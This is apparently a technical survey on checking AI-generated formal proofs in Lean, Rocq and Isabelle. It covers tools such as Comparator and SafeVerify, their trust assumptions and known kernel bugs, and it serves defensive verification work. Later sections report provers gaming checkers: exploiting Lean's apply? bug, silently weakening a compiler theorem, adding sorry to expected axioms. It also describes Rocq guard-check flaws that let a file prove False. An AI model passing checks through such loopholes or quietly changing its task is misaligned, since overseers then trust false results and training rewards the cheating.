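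If the submission had set the option for a valid proof, it would have passed, because the kernel would have accepted the proof term. The kernel runs the checks that the option skipped, so Comparator does not need to look for the option and won't reject a valid proof just because a model copied a debugging option from somewhere.

Other submissions fail earlier, at the axiom check. These include any that use `sorry`, and any that use `native_decide` unless the owner permits its axioms. A file may also crash Lean so that the theorem never reaches the compiled file. Böving pointed out that this doesn't help a submission, because Comparator accepts only what it finds in the export.

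### What the guarantee depends on

Lean FRO's documentation promises that the listed theorems prove the same statements as the challenge, use only permitted axioms and pass the kernel. The promise holds under these assumptions:

- The owner controls or trusts the challenge file's imports and the project's build file.
- Nobody has compiled the solution, or any other possibly hostile file, on the machine before.
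- The sandboxing program and the exporter are installed.
- The sandbox works on this computer, and the solution cannot escape from it.
- Lean's kernel is correct. With nanoda enabled, it is enough if either of the two kernels is correct.
- Comparator is not running under an account with special privileges.

The second assumption worried Boris Alexeev, who checks AI-generated proofs of problems posed by Paul Erdős and usually compiles a solution many times before it is finished. Rute (2025), in *Does anyone use Comparator?*, replied that authors can compile as often as they like if they store the challenge somewhere safe. The final check should combine the challenge and the solution on a fresh machine.

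The sandbox also needs testing. Comparator originally used a program called landrun, which relies on a security feature of the Linux kernel. If that feature is missing, landrun runs without a sandbox and shows no message, according to Lean FRO's May 2026 security notes for its own benchmark. An owner who uses landrun should confirm that a program inside it cannot write outside the permitted directories.

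The assumption about the kernel failed twice in the summer of 2026. Besides the Collatz bug, Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists another bug, which concerned universe levels and also affected Comparator. An owner should therefore set `enable_nanoda` to true.

Comparator also cannot check whether the challenge states the intended theorem. In *FRO's new verifier* (Rute 2025), a discussion from before the tool's release, Rute expected many challenges to contain mistakes. He also noted that many AI-generated proofs never had a separate challenge, so someone would have to extract one from the solution. Böving called doing this automatically "an easy trap", because the method relies on the challenge being trustworthy. Rute suggested instead writing the statement again independently and using the original proof to prove the new version.

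### SafeVerify

SafeVerify is older and simpler. It takes two compiled files, the target with the trusted statements and the submission, and does the following:

1. It passes the declarations in both files through Lean's kernel again.
2. For each declaration in the target, it looks for one in the submission with the same name, kind and type. "Kind" means, for example, theorem or definition, so an unsafe definition called `target` cannot take the place of the theorem.
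3. It requires definitions to have the same body as in the target, unless the target's version depends on `sorry`.
4. It checks that the submission uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

The exception in step 3 can allow more changes than the owner expects. If a finished function `g` in the target calls an unfinished function `f`, then `g` also depends on `sorry`, so the submission may change the body of `g` as well. The documentation suggests rewriting `g` to take a function as an argument, so that it no longer depends on `f`.

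SafeVerify's option `--disallow-partial` rejects any partial definition, such as the function `bigger` from the section on Lean, which let a submission prove a property of a program that never returns. SafeVerify's documentation is inconsistent, because in its list of checks the tool always rejects partial definitions, so an owner who wants this check should set the option explicitly. Comparator documents no such setting and would probably accept the example, because `answer` itself is an ordinary definition.

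SafeVerify doesn't compile the files, so the owner has to provide the sandbox, as well as the source scan for `implemented_by` and similar markers.

The tool rechecks only the two files and trusts everything they import, so it can miss a false lemma in a submitted helper file. `lean4checker` can miss one too when it checks a single module. Comparator exports what the proof depends on, including declarations from other files.

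*h1*, the prover from *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving*, relies on SafeVerify for its final check. Its team compiled each original statement in an isolated environment and stored the result where the prover could not reach it. The team took only the source file from the agent's workspace and never trusted anything the agent had compiled. The team chose SafeVerify because its version can accept a proof of either a conjecture or its negation, and because Comparator's sandbox did not work on the team's machines.

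### Valid proofs that a comparison rejects

Comparing statements exactly can reject a correct proof. In *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?* (Patel, 2025), a discussion about checking AI-generated solutions, Eric Wieser explained that the same text can produce different results in two Lean files. Lean sometimes creates auxiliary declarations while it processes a file and reuses them later. If an extra lemma in the solution causes Lean to create one under a different name, the theorem's statement may refer to that name, and an exact comparison then fails.

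Some tools instead treat two statements as matching if they are definitionally equal, meaning that Lean's rules of computation make them the same. This is the default in *verify_proof*, the verification tool in Axiom Math's cloud service. According to its documentation, turning this default off makes the comparison faster but may "very rarely" reject valid proofs.

A check based on definitional equality can still reject correct proofs. Thomas Zhu, who works on the theorem prover Seed-Prover, said that his team's check had rejected some because of the line `open Classical`. The team had added this line as a standard header, and it can change how Lean interprets a statement in a way that computation does not undo. The team inspected these cases by hand.

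Lean FRO's *Lean Eval*, the organisation's own benchmark, uses a different arrangement. The model writes its proof in a file called `Submission.lean`, and the benchmark supplies the solution file that Comparator reads. For a theorem that says 2 + 2 = 4, the solution file would contain essentially this:

```
theorem target : 2 + 2 = 4 := by
  exact Submission.target
```

Comparator checks that this theorem matches the challenge exactly, but the submitted theorem only has to be definitionally equal to it, because `exact` accepts a proof whose type matches after computation. This should prevent many false rejections without weakening the final comparison.

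Patel's results give some idea of how often correct proofs fail. In late 2025, Patel ran coding agents on several Lean benchmarks and passed every proof that compiled without `sorry` to SafeVerify:

| Model | Compiled | Accepted by SafeVerify |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 234 | 203 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 92 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 39 |

SafeVerify rejected 39 of the 371 proofs, and Patel attributed most of these rejections to `native_decide`. Some of the others were justified, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally added axioms despite instructions not to. Differences between the files therefore caused false rejections for at most about one proof in twenty, and probably far fewer.

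### Proofs that need native evaluation

Many of the proofs that failed because of `native_decide` were of true statements. One used it to show that the greatest common divisor of 90 and 92 is 2. Another was for a 1990 Putnam competition problem that asks how many pairs of subsets of {1, ..., 10} satisfy a certain condition. The model had Lean check all of the about one million pairs and confirm that the answer is 17,711. Patel found the first use harmless but the second "egregious", because Putnam contestants cannot use brute force.

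The tools reject both because the kernel has no proof to check. An owner could add the axioms for native evaluation to Comparator's permitted list, but Böving said that `native_decide` would then be "as exploitable as ever". Since Lean 4.29, the owner also cannot easily list these axioms' names in advance.

For small calculations, the model can usually avoid the problem. `decide` would probably be enough for the greatest common divisor, and the variant `decide +kernel` lets the kernel do the whole calculation. SafeVerify's documentation suggests ReplaceNativeDecide, a separate tool that replaces `native_decide` with explicit proofs. Patel had not told the models to avoid native evaluation, and thought a better prompt would have prevented most of these failures. Some calculations are too large for the kernel, so a benchmark that needs them can provide only a weaker guarantee.

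### Running time and setup

In October 2025, Böving reported that Comparator took 20 seconds to check a recent proof of an Erdős problem, using one core of a desktop processor and a downloaded copy of Mathlib. He said this included rechecking Mathlib. Lean's kernel takes about half an hour to check the whole library, so Comparator presumably checked only the parts the proof depends on.

Twenty seconds is acceptable for a final result, but Böving himself considered it too slow for training, and guessed that a check there should take a second or less. At 20 seconds each, 10,000 proofs would take about 56 hours on one core, or 52 minutes on 64 cores. Jannis Limperg explained that the expensive graphics processors are idle while a training run waits for its results. Rute noted that the total time is lower if many proofs fail to compile, because the scorer can reject those immediately.

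Böving said the scorer could save time by treating theorems from a trusted library as permitted axioms, so that the kernel would not check their proofs again. He did not want this in Comparator, because people would no longer know what it meant for a proof to have passed. Niels Voss asked that any faster version at least have a different name.

Axiom Math's `verify_proof` takes the faster approach. It keeps Mathlib loaded and by default replaces the submission's imports with its own. The sample output in its documentation shows 0.16 seconds for a one-line theorem. However, it trusts the Lean session in which the submission runs, and the documentation recommends slower, isolated tools for untrusted code. The company also offers Comparator as a separate service, though according to Axiom Math's *comparator*, an early version worked only with Lean 4.21.0.

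Setup was difficult at first. Landrun required Linux and the programming language Go, which other Lean tools do not need. In January 2026, James E Hanson spent much of a day trying to get Comparator to check a one-line theorem. Comparator first could not find the challenge, then could not read the challenge's compiled file, and worked only after he went back to an older version of Lean. Kim Morrison responded by publishing versions of Comparator and the exporter that match each Lean release.

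The Lean versions that Lean Eval now uses include Comparator, the exporter and nanoda, so their versions always match. According to Lean FRO, users only have to install bubblewrap, the sandboxing program that has replaced landrun there. Bubblewrap still requires Linux.

### Benchmarks and leaderboards that use the tools

The benchmark Lean Eval counts a problem as solved only if Comparator accepts the solution. The benchmark's problems are hard to formalise but usually have known proofs. In May 2026 it used only Lean's kernel, because nanoda had trouble with text strings. It now requires both Lean's kernel and nanoda to accept every proof. Axiom Math's prover led Lean FRO's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* in early September 2026, with 264 problems solved.

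*AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark based on advanced mathematics textbooks, uses project folders that Lean Eval generates. The agent works in a disposable copy, and the scorer takes only the proof file and any helper files from it. The benchmark runs on Lean 4.32.2, which includes the fix for the Collatz bug but not the one for universe levels, which came in version 4.33.0. Its results are therefore more reliable if nanoda has also checked the proofs.

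*FrontierMath Erdős* also requires proofs to pass Comparator. The agent has full use of a command line in one container (an isolated environment with its own files). Comparator runs in another container with a clean copy of Lean. Neither container has network access. Changes the agent makes to its copy of Mathlib don't affect the final check.

PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam problems, has used SafeVerify to check some of the solutions on its leaderboard. SafeVerify's developer also maintains versions for checking published proofs by DeepSeek Prover V2, Kimina-Prover and Seed-Prover, each of which used an older release of Lean. Outside AI research, the *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder* uses Comparator to confirm the grades it gives students' homework.

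*LeanParanoia* looks for known tricks in a proof without comparing it with a trusted statement, and its documentation recommends checking important proofs with a tool that does. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes results from the benchmark ProofBench, says that the Lean 4 compiler checks the proofs. That description doesn't explain how the scorer makes sure that the model proved the original statement.

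### Building the same check for Rocq and Isabelle

Comparator and SafeVerify work only with Lean. A scorer for Rocq can put together a similar check from existing parts. The owner first writes the statement as a definition in a file called `Challenge.v`:

```
Definition statement : Prop :=
  forall n m : nat, n + m = m + n.
```

The scorer compiles this file and stores the result where the submission cannot change it. It then compiles `Submission.v` in a container without network access, using its own command line, and copies only the compiled file to a clean container. There it compiles a third file:

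```
Require Challenge Submission.
Definition check : Challenge.statement := Submission.target.
Print Assumptions check.
```

Rocq accepts `check` only if the submitted theorem has the owner's statement as its type, up to computation, so differences in wording that don't affect the meaning don't cause a rejection. If the statement uses a data type the owner defined, the submission has to import it from `Challenge`, because Rocq treats two separately defined data types as different even if their text is identical.

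The scorer then compares the output of `Print Assumptions` with its list of permitted axioms and runs `rocqchk -o` on the compiled files. It needs both because each can miss something the other reports. These checks are still weaker than Comparator with nanoda, since `rocqchk` shares code with Rocq's kernel.

For Isabelle, the contest judge by Haslbeck and Wimmer already has the most important safeguard, which is to read the final statement using only the organisers' definitions. A scorer can add a container, its own `ROOT` file, and checks for untrusted oracles and new axioms.

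Separating the proof from the session is harder in Isabelle, which normally stores no proof to export. A container protects the rest of the machine, but ML code in the submission could still affect the result. The scorer therefore has to ban such code or record full proofs and check them elsewhere.

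## Whether generated proofs should be treated as hostile

How much checking a generated proof needs depends partly on what the scorer's owner assumes about the model that wrote it. If the model is assumed only to make mistakes, the scorer mainly has to catch unfinished proofs, added axioms and the occasional misused option, and the proof assistant's own assumption report catches most of these. If the model may write whatever gets past the scorer, the assumption report is not enough, because a file can interfere with the report or use a bug that the report doesn't show.

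The Lean Language Reference classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, yet it also says that Comparator should be necessary only in high-risk situations, such as proof marketplaces, competitions with high rewards, and unaligned AI. These two passages are hard to reconcile unless most users read the proofs they get from a model. A mathematician who asks for one lemma can read its proof, but a training run produces too many files for anyone to read. It also rewards the model for each file that passes, so it resembles the high-reward competitions on the manual's list.

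Many scorers use fairly modest checks even though their designers describe models with suspicion. Viennot, Baudart and Lelarge (2026), in *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface*, write that agents working in Rocq "sometimes try to cheat". Their scorer requires the imports and statement to be unchanged, and rejects new imports, axioms and unfinished proofs. It then recompiles the file in a clean directory and compares the output of `Print Assumptions` with a list of standard axioms. Their description of the scorer mentions no separate checker.

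### Why intention matters little

The argument for treating generated proofs as hostile does not depend on the model being deceptive. Suppose that in 10,000 attempts at a hard theorem, a model writes one correct proof and 10 files that pass the scorer without proving anything. Ten of the 11 accepted files are then invalid. If the scorer's result is the training reward, training makes the model more likely to write files like those 10.

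On an easy theorem that the model proves in half its attempts, the same fault would affect only about 10 of 5,010 accepted files. A scorer can therefore look reliable in tests on easy problems and still give mostly false results on the hardest ones.

Strict checks can also reject valid proofs. Viennot and colleagues found that their ban on new imports could do this, because some of Rocq's standard arithmetic tactics need an import. After they loaded these tactics in advance, a small model gained 99 successes and lost 5 in 488 attempts at competition problems. Part of the gain probably came from the model using the tactics more often, so the number of valid proofs rejected before the change is unknown.

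### The `apply?` bug

The best-documented false proofs from a trained model involve `apply?`, a Lean tactic that searches the library for a lemma that could prove the current goal. People use it while they are writing a proof and then replace it with the lemma it suggests. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, versions of Lean before 4.20.0 could handle it wrongly as follows:

1. `apply?` fails to prove the goal and fills the gap with a `sorry`, without reporting an error.
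2. Lean finds a problem with the universe levels in the same theorem and stops processing it, again without showing an error.
3. Lean normally gives its warning about `sorry` when it adds the finished theorem. It never gets that far, so there is no warning.
4. The file compiles cleanly, but the theorem does not exist.

The paper identifies at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that relied on this bug. One was for miniF2F, a benchmark of school competition problems. Two were for PutnamBench and came from the 7-billion-parameter version of the model.

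One of them was for a 2005 problem about a square matrix with n rows, in which every entry is 1 or −1 and the rows are mutually orthogonal. The task is to show that if an a × b block contains only 1s, then ab is at most n. The model rewrote ab using Mathlib's cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, including infinite ones. It then used `apply?` for the inequality, which was all that had to be proved. The cardinal numbers caused the trouble with universe levels.

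The proof uses cardinal numbers, which a problem about a finite matrix does not need. The other Putnam proof, about pairs of polynomials, also uses them unnecessarily. A model is unlikely to arrive at this combination twice by chance, so training probably reinforced it. Direct evidence would require counts of the pattern before and after training. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) notes that DeepSeek's developers described the pattern in their technical report.

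*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* concludes that provers trained with reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Three proofs from one family of models are too few to support a claim about any loophole, but they do show that a prover can come to rely on one that its developers did not intend.

The paper also suggests that Comparator would not catch the `apply?` bug. This seems mistaken, since Comparator accepts only theorems that it finds in the exported proof. A `#print axioms` query would also fail, because there is no theorem to query. A scorer would miss the bug if it relied on a clean compile or treated missing output as a pass.

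### A search rewarded by the compiler

Vamshi and Yang's study of August 2026 provides the most useful numbers. They used Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores many possible lines of work and spends more effort on those that have scored well. The search works as follows:

1. A model proposes four possible next steps for the proof, in plain English. Each becomes a branch of the tree.
2. For each branch, the model writes a number of complete Lean proofs.
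3. A server compiles the proofs and checks them for `sorry`. The branch's reward is the share of proofs that pass, plus a score between 0 and 1 from a model that judges how useful the step is.
4. The search selects a branch to extend and repeats the process, for four rounds in all.

To select a branch, the search computes Q + √2 · √(ln P / V) for each branch, where Q is the branch's average reward so far, V is its number of visits, and P is its parent's number of visits. The first term favours branches that have done well, and the second favours those rarely tried.

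A false proof that compiles raises Q just as a correct one does. With two proofs per branch, one false success adds 0.5 to that branch's reward, so the search may return to that branch. Because the models did not change during the experiment, it tests only what happens when a search follows the compiler's result and cannot show what training on that result would do.

The study compared this search with whole-proof sampling, in which the model simply writes the same number of complete proofs. Vamshi and Yang then ran `#print axioms` on every proof that had compiled, for three models and four benchmarks. The false proofs all came from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on PutnamBench, which has 659 problems in this version:

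| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems apparently solved | Solutions that depend on `sorryAx` | Solutions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-proof sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Whole-proof sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

Between 31% and 44% of the apparent solutions were false. With whole-proof sampling, going from 32 to 128 attempts added five apparent solutions but only one real one.

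Tree search produced more than twice as many false solutions as whole-proof sampling, but it also produced more real ones. At 128 attempts, the share of solutions that were false was almost the same for both methods, at 43% and 44%. These results therefore give little reason to think that tree search favoured false proofs, and Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the counts to that. Each PutnamBench figure also comes from a single run.

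The other two models, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a version of Kimina-Prover, produced no accepted proof that depended on `sorryAx`. On a set of 200 graduate-level physics problems, DeepSeek's model wrote the suspicious pattern for only one problem, and none of those attempts compiled. Vamshi and Yang suggest the model did not know the physics definitions well enough to write a file in which the trick would work.

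The study used Lean 4.15.0, which still had the bug. Unlike those in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, its false theorems existed and had `sorryAx` in their axiom lists. The example that Vamshi and Yang print contains no cardinal numbers and uses `apply?` as a last resort after several other tactics, so it may have reached the `sorry` by a slightly different route.

Both sides can use these results. A large share of one model's successes were false even though they had passed a compiler and a search for `sorry`, which supports treating generated proofs with suspicion. But Lean's own axiom list exposed all the false proofs counted here, and a newer version of Lean would also have exposed them. The audit was less suited to finding other kinds of false proof because, as Vamshi and Yang acknowledge, it relies on Lean's kernel and axiom tracking.

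### Agents that change the task

The problems researchers describe in Rocq are mostly changed statements and unfinished proofs. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes a model that was proving that a compiler preserves program behaviour and got stuck on programs that run forever. Without reporting the difficulty, it removed the theorem's limit on the number of computation steps and filled in zero where the proof needed such a number. The report calls this kind of silent change the most concerning behaviour its authors saw.

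The same model also made an ordinary mistake. It wrongly assumed that certain variables in the compiled program could never coincide, and it corrected the proof once the problem was clear. A scorer that records only pass or fail cannot distinguish such a mistake from an attempt to avoid the task, and has to reject both.

*RAIN* (2026), a system in which agents write Rocq proofs for software verification, ignores the agent's claim of success. Its verifier compiles the project, checks that the statement is unchanged, searches the target file for commands such as `Admitted` and `Abort`, and looks for new axioms anywhere in the project. These checks fit the failures researchers have reported. But they would probably miss the looping function from the section on Rocq, because a function defined with the guard check off is neither an axiom nor an unfinished proof. Adding the typing flags to the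 search, or running `Print Assumptions`, would catch it.

### Bugs that need no switch

A scorer that rejects every switch can still accept a false proof if the kernel has a bug. Two public entries in Red Hat's bug tracker, both dated 24 August 2026, describe faults in Rocq's guard check that version 9.2.0 fixed.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72703 rocq* (2026) concerns groups of functions that call one another inside a larger recursive function. The guard check determines whether an argument stays the same from call to call. In the affected versions, it checked only a function's calls to itself and missed calls between different functions in the group. An argument could therefore grow while Rocq still treated it as small enough for the recursion to end. This allows a number that equals its own successor, from which `False` follows. The fault first appeared in Coq 8.20.

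The fault in Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72705 rocq* (2026) arises when a recursive function passes itself to another function as an argument. Rocq looks inside the other function and finds the hidden recursive call if that function is an ordinary definition, but the affected versions did not follow the call if it was also recursive. A user can then define a type that equals its own negation and derive `False` by applying an element of it to itself, much as with the type `bad` in the section on Rocq.

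Neither proof of `False` needs an axiom, a plugin or an unsafe flag, so a word filter would find nothing to reject. `Print Assumptions` reports both as closed under the global context. `rocqchk` might not help either, if it uses the same guard check as the kernel. The simplest protection is to use a version with the fixes, though this doesn't protect against unreported faults. CVE-2026-72714, the universe fault described earlier, at least requires the file to turn off a check once.

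As with the gaps in functors, a fallible author is unlikely to trigger these bugs by accident. The risk is larger if a training run keeps every proof that passes, because the model then needs to find the construction only once for the reward to reinforce it.

It is unclear how readily models would find such bugs without being asked. In 2026 Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to search for proofs of `False`, but a deliberate search like this doesn't show whether a model would look for a contradiction when asked to prove an ordinary theorem.

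### A bet on whether experts would notice

Two practitioners who agree that models will cheat have bet on whether people will catch the cheating. They identify themselves as Max and Thomas in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Max has about eight years' experience with formal methods. Thomas works at the Mathlib Initiative, writing and reviewing programs that extend Lean.

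Max wins $256 if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator but has a flaw that takes at least 48 hours to find. At least two experienced Lean programmers must have spent time on it. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle error in the statement.

Max argues that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat, and that Lean is an obvious target because laboratories want tasks that can be scored automatically. He also suggests, as an open question, that some of the Lean bugs OpenAI reported may have been found when a model exploited them during training.

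Thomas expects more bugs too, but thinks experts have the advantage. Code that interferes with Lean has to call certain distinctive functions, which are usually easy to find. Comparator's exported proof contains no code that could run, so an expert can load it into a fresh session and examine it in many ways. If a trick gets past one kind of inspection, another will often catch it. He is less confident about very long proofs, where a small exploit could be hidden among millions of lines.

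These defences work for a published proof of an important result, which experts have a reason to study. They offer little protection in training, where usually nobody reads an accepted file. Thomas could win the bet even if a training run somewhere rewarded thousands of false proofs. Both authors also worry about the resulting model. They argue that if it learns in training to get past both the kernel and a laboratory's monitoring, it could probably deceive many people as well.

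### What models have been seen to do

A search of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no case in which a model, without being asked, turned off one of Rocq's three checks, used Isabelle's `skip_proofs` or `quick_and_dirty`, or set Lean's `debug.skipKernelTC`. The search did not cover the system cards that AI labs publish with new models.

Researchers have observed related behaviour:

| Observed | Inferred |
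|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 wrote proofs that passed because of the `apply?` bug. | Training on a compiler's result taught it to do so. |
| Models weakened statements, added axioms against instructions and used `native_decide`. | They would also turn off kernel checks if this earned a reward. |
| An agent in the *Vero* benchmark used `implemented_by` to run code that its proof did not cover. | Agents will use other markers in the same way. |
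| An agent added `sorry` to a project's list of expected axioms. | Agents will interfere with stronger checks too. |

The false Collatz proof is hard to place in this table because it is unclear how much of the exploit the model devised itself.

The inferences are plausible. The switches are in public manuals and test files, so models have probably seen them, and one line of Rocq is much simpler than the detour through cardinal numbers. But ordinary proof files rarely contain the switches, and a model that never tries one cannot receive a reward for it.

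The lack of reports may also reflect what scorers record. If a scorer rejects a file and stores only "fail", nobody learns that the file contained a switch. If a compile-only scorer accepts the file, the scorer's owner counts the proof as correct. Weak models also provide little evidence about cheating. *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (Ryan, Erfan and colleagues, 2026) gave six general-purpose models one attempt at each of 100 theorems from real Coq projects and told them not to add axioms or leave proofs unfinished. Only 21 of the 600 proofs passed. Models that fail this often, and that receive no reward for passing, have little opportunity to learn to cheat.

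The evidence so far supports a middle position, since an assumption report and a comparison with the trusted statement would have caught nearly all the false proofs that researchers have attributed to models. But this evidence comes mostly from cases that someone had a way of detecting, and we can infer little from it about a long training run against a fixed scorer. In such a run, it is safer to treat every file as hostile, because accepting a false proof affects the model as well as the score.

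### Data that would settle the question

Laboratories could answer much of this from the files their training runs already produce. For each switch, they would need to count how many samples contain it, how many of those compile and how many receive a reward, at several points during training. If the switch appears at a steady, very low rate, that would suggest accidents, whereas a rate that rises along with the rewards would suggest that the model is learning to use it.

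The count should not rely on a text search alone. In Rocq, a program can read the typing flags stored with each declaration, and in Isabelle, it can read the oracles attached to each theorem. Lean does not record the use of `debug.skipKernelTC`, so the laboratory would have to search the source and replay the proofs through the kernel.

Researchers without access to a training run could score one fixed set of generated proofs under several configurations, from a simple compile to a sandboxed comparison with a second kernel. They would then need to determine whether each file that passes one configuration but fails a stricter one is a false proof, a harmless use of a switch, or a correct proof rejected by mistake. Vamshi and Yang did this for two configurations, and Patel did it with SafeVerify, but neither included Rocq or Isabelle. Ryan and colleagues already pass each Coq proof through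 a source scan, compilation, `Print Assumptions` and `coqchk`, so a similar study with stronger models could report how many proofs fail at each stage.
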